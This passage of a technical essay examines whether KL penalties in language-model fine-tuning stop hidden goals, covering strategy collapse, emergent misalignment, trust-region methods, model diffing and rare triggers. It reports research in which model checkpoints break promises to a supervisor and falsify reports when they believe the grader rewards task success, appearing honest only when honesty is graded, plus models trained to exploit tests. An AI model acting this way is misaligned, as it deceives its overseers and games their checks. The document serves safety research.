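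They also measured each model's surprisal (negative log-probability) on harmful responses compared with safe ones, and this did not predict the outcome either. But their measure averages surprisal over tokens, so it could miss a decisive one. If a harmful response differs from a safe one only in an opening that the model writes once in 1,000 tries, the opening adds 6.9 nats of surprisal, or 0.035 nats per token over a 200-token response. The first premise is therefore hard to check in advance, even for fairly common strategies.

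### What training selects

The second premise says that training selects a strategy, which requires some way of telling strategies apart. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a paper on strategy collapse, groups responses by how they change together during training. For a response $y_i$ to prompt $x$, let

$$U_i=\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

the direction in which the model's parameters $\theta$ should move to make that response more likely. A small training step on response $j$, with learning rate $\eta$ and reward signal $A_j$, changes the log-probability of response $i$ by about

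$$\eta A_j\,U_i^\top U_j.$$

If $U_i^\top U_j$ is positive, rewarding one response also makes the other more likely. Roughly, two responses belong to the same strategy if this product is positive and if, for every other sampled response, their products with it are similar.

The definition matched meaning fairly well, even though it does not refer to meaning. Among correct solutions to mathematics problems, pairs that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on learning rate and response length, common RLVR algorithms push nearly all the probability for a prompt onto a single strategy. In its experiments on the 2026 AIME problems, accuracy eventually fell abruptly with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty.

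This is good evidence that training can select among strategies even with a KL penalty. But the strategies were different ways of solving the same problem, so a shift between them, such as from geometry to algebra, is not a change of goal. The collapse was also easy to notice because accuracy fell.

The paper's remedy is to prompt the model with several methods for each problem and penalise any method that gains probability faster than the others. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME problems, compared with 43.3% when trained with GRPO, with or without a KL penalty. Prompting with several methods did not help on its own. Penalising shifts between strategies may therefore preserve the model's strategies better than penalising all changes in the text equally.

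### Following through on a choice

The third premise holds for behaviour that the reference model would continue by itself, such as the silence of the teacher trained by Cohen and colleagues. It fails for a goal that requires many separate departures from the reference model, as may happen over a long task. A KL budget for the whole task therefore restricts an agent much more if it must depart repeatedly from the reference model's usual behaviour than if it only has to start a role that the reference model would continue.

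Part of the fourth premise concerns how KL is reported, and that part would no longer apply if developers published the total KL as well as the average per token. But the total covers only the prompts on which they measure it, and in large RLVR runs it may not be small. The token swaps in *Sparse but Critical* implied a total of at least 66 nats for the mixed model that reproduced DAPO's accuracy, and a total that large rules out very few strategies.

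### From strategy to goal

Evidence that training re-ranked a few tokens does not show that it changed the model's goal. A test for a changed goal has to vary which actions would serve each possible goal and see which goal the model follows. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran such a test on checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

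The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is a poor way to test this, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse.

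Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be the share of responses with feature $f$ when the model believes that the grader $G$ wants it and another authority $D$ wants the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The second authority is needed because models otherwise tended to infer that everyone shared the one preference they had read about, so a model that wrote list comprehensions might have been trying to please the user.

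Højmark and colleagues tested three coding style choices on 14 coding evaluations at four checkpoints. The average gap in the grader's favour grew over training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those three authorities changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

They then used the same method on honesty. In the test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its task. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

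| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint would look very honest to anyone who tested it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

This is the best evidence here for the fifth premise, since the same sensitivity to the grader affected both trivial style choices and the decision to break a promise. However, it does not show a single stable goal. The increase was weak or uncertain on some of the coding evaluations, where the models may have recalled the documents less often. The definition also covers both models that value reward for itself and models that seek it to protect some other goal, and these two kinds might behave differently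 from each other once nobody is grading them.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It nearly always identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader.

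The experiments also included models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit tests. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the exploiter. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that neither exploiting tests nor seeking reward implies the other. A model can learn to skip difficult tests without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well wherever good behaviour scores best.

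The study compares behaviour rather than KL divergence, and a long capabilities run has probably moved the model far from its starting point. It shows that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to, but not that this happens at a small divergence. It also shows how a KL measurement could miss such a change, since two checkpoints could give the same probabilities on every prompt in a test set and still react differently to documents that change their beliefs about the grader.

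### The case for anchoring

None of this means that a KL penalty is useless against hidden goals. For training to select a hidden goal, that goal usually has to earn more reward than the intended one. Suppose a single weight determines how often a model seeks the grader's approval instead of serving the user, and training can change only that weight. If seeking approval earns $\Delta$ more reward on average, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies its odds by

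$$e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

When the grader is always right, $\Delta$ is zero and the odds stay the same as in the reference model. If the grader is sometimes wrong, the odds depend heavily on the penalty strength $\beta$. Suppose the reference model seeks approval one time in a million, and that seeking approval earns 0.02 more reward. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the optimal policy seeks approval about 7 times in a million. With $\beta$ at 0.001, it does so 99.8% of the time. Anchoring can therefore keep a hidden goal from taking over when the grader has only small flaws, provided the penalty is strong enough and training comes close to the optimum.

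On-policy training itself also tends to keep a model close to the reference model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier knowledge and abilities better than supervised fine-tuning that performs similarly on the new task. The KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, determined how much a model forgot. They argue that, among the many solutions to a task, on-policy reinforcement learning favours those with a small KL divergence from the base model.

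That is reassuring about accidental damage, which may include the loss of safety training, but less so about a strategy that the reward favours. Of all the policies that make such a strategy common, the one with the smallest KL divergence leaves everything else as it was, so it is also the one where an outside observer is least likely to notice the change.

### Emergent misalignment under KL penalties

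The most direct tests of anchoring come from work on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four fields. A judge model then rated its answers to general questions and to new questions in the same field. The anchoring penalty was 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model on the training text. Each figure is the share of misaligned answers in a single run.

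| Fine-tuning data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment in every field. Part of the reason may be that the model learned less, since misalignment within the field also fell by 31% to 62%. Comparing it with an unpenalised model, stopped early at the same rate of misalignment within the field, would show how much of the reduction came from learning less.

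These results also show that broad misalignment can require little divergence. The original model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions. Fine-tuning on the medical data raised that rate to 19.75%, which by the binary bound requires a KL divergence of at least 0.9 nats per response. The bound is rough because the starting rate may come from a single answer, and the actual fine-tuning surely produced a larger divergence. But 0.9 nats spread over 100 tokens averages less than 0.01 nats per token, so in principle a model could diverge that little and still give misaligned answers to a fifth of ordinary questions.

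Kaczér and colleagues point out that the KL penalty restricts harmless and harmful changes alike. They tested this with algebra problems that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed symbols. With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing, although the task was harmless. After training on the medical data with the same penalty, more than a third of the model's medical answers were still misaligned.

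The failure on algebra is larger than expected from the stated objective. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million. If the loss and the penalty use the same averaging, the optimum at a penalty coefficient of 0.1 gives that token a probability of about 69%. Something else in the training probably contributed, such as the scaling of the KL term or the limited number of steps. This is another reason not to infer a model's divergence from a penalty coefficient.

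The penalty reduced performance less on more realistic tasks. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model was weak, was slightly higher with the penalty than without it. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, accuracy started at 66%. It rose to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with $\beta$ at 0.1, but fell to 61% with $\beta$ at 1.0.

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on which prompts it covers. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice while applying a KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of good behaviour. This preserved general alignment better than mixing the examples into the training data, though the model learned the medical task somewhat less well. In another experiment, they trained a small model on mathematics data in which the user's proposed answer was always right,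 and it learned to agree with wrong answers too. Only examples close to the mathematics task prevented this on that task. A penalty may therefore miss a new tendency if it covers only prompts where that tendency would not show.

The protection may not last either. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, which found that a little further training without the penalty was enough to make the misalignment general again. Soligo and colleagues explain that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in only one field, and is more stable. If so, the penalty keeps the model at a solution that it would tend to leave under ordinary training.

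It is doubtful whether emergent misalignment is a change of goals. Even without a penalty, most answers to general questions were not misaligned. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. A settled goal would probably be less sensitive to superficial features of the data such as response length.

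There is better evidence that the misalignment draws on something already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activations from before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This fits the first premise, that training selects from what the reference model can already do. But some questions may be likely to get harmful answers from any damaged model, and the activations would reflect that too.

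### Plans, sentences and the size of each change

Contributors to AI safety forums have argued about how much a KL penalty restrains a model's plans. One pointed out that training methods increasingly raise the probability of good actions while changing the policy as little as possible. On this view, a model trained to rescue people through the front door is unlikely to blow up the building to get them out faster, unless similar plans have worked for it before. The contributor added that training would ideally limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions.

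A commenter replied that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences, so it prevents gibberish but still allows fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to a blatant exploit. The commenter is right that the penalty gives plans no more weight than style, but it does limit plans. Always following a plan that the reference model would follow once in a million tries requires a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats, however fluent the text.

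The contributor who raised the example of the burning building also asked whether reward hacking comes from large changes at a few points or small changes at many. They guessed that a few triggers, such as the thought that deleting a test's assertions would make it pass, cause large, isolated changes. If so, researchers might find a single direction in the model's activations that corresponds to deciding to hack.

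The total KL divergence doesn't show whether training made one large change or many small ones. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, and at each step the reference model has an 80% chance of continuing and otherwise abandons the exploit permanently. It completes the exploit in 1.2% of responses. If training raises the chance of continuing to 99% at every step, the model completes the exploit in 82% of responses. No step contributes more than 0.18 nats, and the total is 3.3 nats. If the first word of the response instead determined whether the model would complete the exploit, training could produce the same increase by changing only the probabilities for that word, for a total of 3.2 nats. The largest contribution from any single token would then be about 18 times as large as in the first case.

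## Measurements and constraints that reveal concentrated change

The average KL divergence per token is one of the least informative summaries of how fine-tuning changed a model. If a developer has stored the KL divergence at every token, other summaries can show whether a few tokens account for most of the change. Some training methods set limits on these summaries. The summaries and limits both depend on the text that the developer samples, but comparing the internal activations of the original and fine-tuned models can reveal some changes that never appear in that text.

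### Two models with the same average

Two invented models have the same mean KL divergence per token from a reference model. The restyled model's word choices differ slightly from the reference model's at every token. The redirected model always opens with a word that the reference model opens with only once in 134 responses, and otherwise barely differs from it.

| Measurement (in nats, except length) | Restyled model | Redirected model |
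|---|---|---|
| Response length | 2,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Mean per token | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Total per response | 10 | 5 |
| Largest value at any token | 0.005 | 4.9 |
| 99th percentile of tokens | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Sum over the first ten tokens | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| Sum over all later tokens | 9.95 | 0.1 |

The total KL limits how common any behaviour can have become, but it counts changes in style as much as changes in strategy, so here it is twice as high for the restyled model. The maximum reveals the new opening, but it would also be high for a harmless formatting change. It would miss a change made in many small steps, like the 20-step exploit in the previous section, where no step added more than 0.18 nats. The maximum tends to rise as more tokens are measured, so it is only comparable between samples of similar size.

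The 99th percentile is less sensitive to a single odd token, but it leaves out the top 1% of tokens, or ten in a response of 1,000. By that measure, the redirected model looks 50 times closer to its reference than the restyled one. The percentile works better for changes like SimpleRL's, since the cross-sampling experiment swapped about 75 positions in responses of roughly 1,000 tokens.

Plotting divergence by position works well for a refusal, where the important choice comes first. If the redirected model instead made its choice at a random point in each response, the curve averaged over many responses would be flat at 0.005 nats, just like the restyled model's. A more robust measure is the share of total divergence that comes from the 1% of tokens with the highest divergence in each response, wherever they fall. That share is 1% for the restyled model and 98% for the redirected one. Resampling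 is still needed to test whether those tokens affect the outcome.

These figures are most reliable when computed from the full next-token distributions. If a developer has only the probabilities of the tokens drawn, Li and colleagues recommend the k2 estimate for finding outliers, because it treats rises and falls alike, and k3 for averages. A hundredfold change from a token's probability under the policy that drew it gives a k2 of 10.6 in either direction, while k3 is 94.4 for a rise and 3.6 for a fall.

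### Discarding a whole response

Trust Region Masking, which Li and colleagues proposed in December 2025, uses the maximum as a limit during training. It addresses the gap between the policy being trained and the copy that generated its samples. The two differ partly because training updates the policy after the samples are drawn, and partly because developers generate text and train with different software, which rounds numbers slightly differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token. In an example from Li and colleagues, this changes a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001.

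Most training methods estimate the benefit of an update token by token, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the two policies move apart. If no token has a KL divergence above $\delta$ and a response has $T$ tokens, the classical bound on the error in average reward is

$$T(T-1)\,\delta.$$

With 4,096 tokens and $\delta=0.0001$, the bound is 1,677. The reward in this example is at most 1, so the bound is useless.

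Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds. If the two policies' distributions over whole responses have a total variation distance of 0.05, the best of these bounds gives 4.1 for the same example. That is about 400 times tighter, but still four times the largest possible reward. The total variation distance alone guarantees that average reward changes by at most 0.05.

All of these bounds require a limit on the largest per-token divergence, which the total KL can't provide. The method therefore computes the exact divergence at every token of a sampled response and discards the whole response if any token exceeds the limit. If it dropped only that token, the later tokens would stay in the training data even though they follow a token that the current policy might almost never generate.

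As Li and colleagues explain, the guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the sampling policy could reach, including those it didn't sample. The method discards nothing when the limit holds everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't apply whenever the method discards a response. In practice, the method is useful as a warning sign (they suggest checking that it keeps more than 70% of responses) and for removing the most erratic gradients.

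The method also rejects longer responses more often. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, it keeps 90% of 1,000-token responses but only 5% of 30,000-token ones. Li and colleagues suggest variants that average over the response instead, but these give a weaker guarantee.

Their experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. Either limiting the maximum to 0.05 nats or limiting the average to 0.001 kept training stable. When they doubled both limits, neither kept it stable alone, but the two together did. This is decent evidence that the maximum and the average catch different problems, though it comes from one model. The experiment isn't evidence for the theory, because a limit of 0.05 nats is 500 times the one in the worked example and puts the classical bound above 800,000.

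### Why early tokens get a stricter limit

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the limit on how much training can change a model's predictions at each token should depend on the token's position. Their method, CPPO, is stricter on early tokens because the error in the training estimate grows with the length of the text that follows.

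To see why, let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the data, $\pi$ the current policy, and $\rho_t$ the ratio of the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\mu$ give to token $t$. Let $F_t$ be the product of these ratios over all tokens after $t$, so that $F_0$ covers the whole response and $F_T=1$. Reweighting the sampled responses gives the exact change in average reward:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(y)\left(F_0-1\right)\right].$$

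The bracket splits into one term per token:

$$F_0-1=(\rho_1-1)F_1+(\rho_2-1)F_2+\dots+(\rho_T-1)F_T.$$

Token-level training replaces every $F_t$ on the right with 1. It accounts for the change at token $t$ but ignores the fact that the current policy would also continue differently afterwards. The size of the resulting error is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)(1-F_t)\right]\right|.$$

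Each term has two factors to bound. The average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is $2u_t$, where $u_t$ is the average total variation distance between the two next-token distributions at position $t$. The average size of the other factor is twice the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response.

To bound that distance, imagine both policies writing the rest of the response side by side and choosing the same token whenever possible. If the distance at each token is at most $\ell$, they part ways at any given step with probability at most $\ell$. Over the $T-t$ remaining steps, they part ways with probability at most $(T-t)\ell$. For rewards between −1 and 1, this gives

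$$\text{error}\le4\ell\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t)\,u_t.$$

In a 1,000-token response, a deviation at the first token therefore has a weight of 999, and the same deviation at token 900 has a weight of 100. (Setting every $u_t$ to the limit $\ell$ and applying Pinsker's inequality recovers the classical bound of $T(T-1)\delta$.) The weight describes how wrong the training estimate could be in the worst case. Early tokens don't necessarily matter more to the answer, and a late decision to check the arithmetic can still determine it.

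CPPO applies this idea gently. Its position weight falls linearly from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, so the last token may diverge 25% more than the first. It also caps the divergence accumulated so far. Suppose, ignoring position weights, that the limit per token is 0.15 and the cap on the running average is 0.02, both in total variation distance. After 100 tokens that average 0.01, the limit for the next token is still 0.15. After 100 tokens that average 0.021, it drops to 0.05. CPPO blocks an update that exceeds the limit only if it would move the sampled token's probability further from its value under the data-generating policy.

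Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. DPPO, the closest alternative, applies one limit on total variation distance to every token. One version of Trust Region Masking limits the maximum KL over a response, and the other limits the average.

| Method | 1.7B, post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
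| GRPO | 27.91% | 8.89% | 23.96% | 38.19% |
| DPPO | 28.19% | 10.90% | 28.89% | 49.23% |
| Trust Region Masking, maximum | 25.21% | 9.72% | 26.73% | 20.27% |
| Trust Region Masking, average | 26.87% | 11.70% | 27.98% | 48.96% |
| CPPO | 31.88% | 12.78% | 31.11% | 54.79% |

CPPO also beat the two other methods tested. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same 90 problems, which inflates every method's score. The maximum limit's poor result on the largest model is consistent with its bias against long responses, since that model could write up to 16,000 tokens and the others up to 8,000.

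Further runs on the smallest models suggest that both parts of CPPO help. Either part alone beat DPPO, and shuffling the position-dependent limits among the tokens made results worse. Mao and colleagues also compared CPPO, with KL limits of 0.1 per token and 0.002 on the running average, to a method that used the same limits to discard whole responses. CPPO did better than DPPO, while discarding whole responses only matched it, so the gain doesn't come only from the choice of limits.

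CPPO and DPPO use only the sampled token to judge whether an update moves the policy further from the one that generated the data. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, show that this can give the wrong answer. Suppose the data-generating policy gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and the current policy gives them 80%, 11% and 9%. Raising the second token's probability seems to increase the divergence, because it is already above 10%. But a gradient step that raises it also lowers the first token's probability, which is far above 50%, and the overall divergence falls. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate whether the divergence will rise or fall from the whole distribution, or from its most likely tokens when the full distribution isn't available.

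### Small steps can still go a long way

These methods compare the current policy with the one that generated the latest data, which also changes during training, so they don't limit the total drift from the original reference model. Suppose a model chooses between two openings and uses one of them 1% of the time. With a limit of 0.15 on total variation distance, each round of training can raise that share by up to 15 percentage points. After seven rounds, the model can use that opening 99% of the time without exceeding the limit in any round.

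Mao and colleagues used no KL penalty toward the original model, so nothing in the objective kept the policy near it. To measure the total drift, a developer has to save the original model and compare the trained model with it. For agents that use tools, this comparison should also include the states the agents reach, as the state-based penalties do.

### Comparing models on unrelated text

*Model diffing* compares a fine-tuned model with its original to find out what training changed. Many of its methods use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that activations can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning even on text unrelated to it.

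Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the first five tokens of each sample. At each position, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. They interpreted this average in two ways. The first translates it into a list of related tokens. The second adds a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning introduced. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the token list included "cat" and "kitty".

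The test used 33 models fine-tuned from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained to treat false facts as true, some to give harmful advice, and some to hide a secret word. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify the subject of each model's fine-tuning. With the activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The relative gap was larger for specific details, which it identified well for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without.

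Minder and colleagues warn that such models are probably too easy to interpret. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by always representing that subject, even where it is irrelevant. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training examples, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

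Later work supports the warning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the strength of each quirk across training methods. Interpretability methods still found some quirks much more easily than others. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into a model's normal preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident.

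Output probabilities also contain information that barely affects KL divergence. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ran both models on unrelated text and counted which tokens' scores had risen most often. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method did, including when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" at some position from one in a million to one in 100,000, that adds only 0.000014 nats to the KL divergence. But if the same token rises in thousands of unrelated contexts, it stands out in the count.

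Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that comparisons of outputs or activations reveal a change only if it leaves a trace on ordinary text. A change that appears only in a rare situation may leave no trace there.

### How many samples a rare trigger takes

No measurement of outputs covers contexts that nobody sampled. Suppose a model behaves differently only when a prompt contains some trigger, and a fraction $p$ of prompts contain it. The chance that $n$ random prompts include at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, a developer needs

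$$n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac3p.$$

For a trigger in one prompt in 10,000, that is about 30,000 prompts. If the model shows the behaviour on only a tenth of the prompts with the trigger, the number rises to about 300,000. If the trigger depends on something that occurs only in deployment, no number of test prompts is enough.

A developer can sample the trigger without noticing it, because an average over prompts can hide even a very large divergence on one of them. A developer who also records the largest total divergence for any single response would see it and could read that response.

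A developer who already knows which prompt and which failure to worry about can use a method that takes less computation than direct sampling. The number of responses that direct sampling needs grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, and zero failures in 2,000 responses shows only that the rate is probably below 0.15%. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to each next-token distribution and continue in that direction past the original model until the failure becomes common. They then use those failures to estimate how often the failure would occur in the actual models.

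The total KL from the original model determines how far the method pushes, and it can be measured without checking any response for failures. Of 41 estimated failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling. With up to about 1,000 checked responses, the method can estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. It can't find a trigger that nobody has thought of, because the developer has to supply the prompts and a test for the failure.
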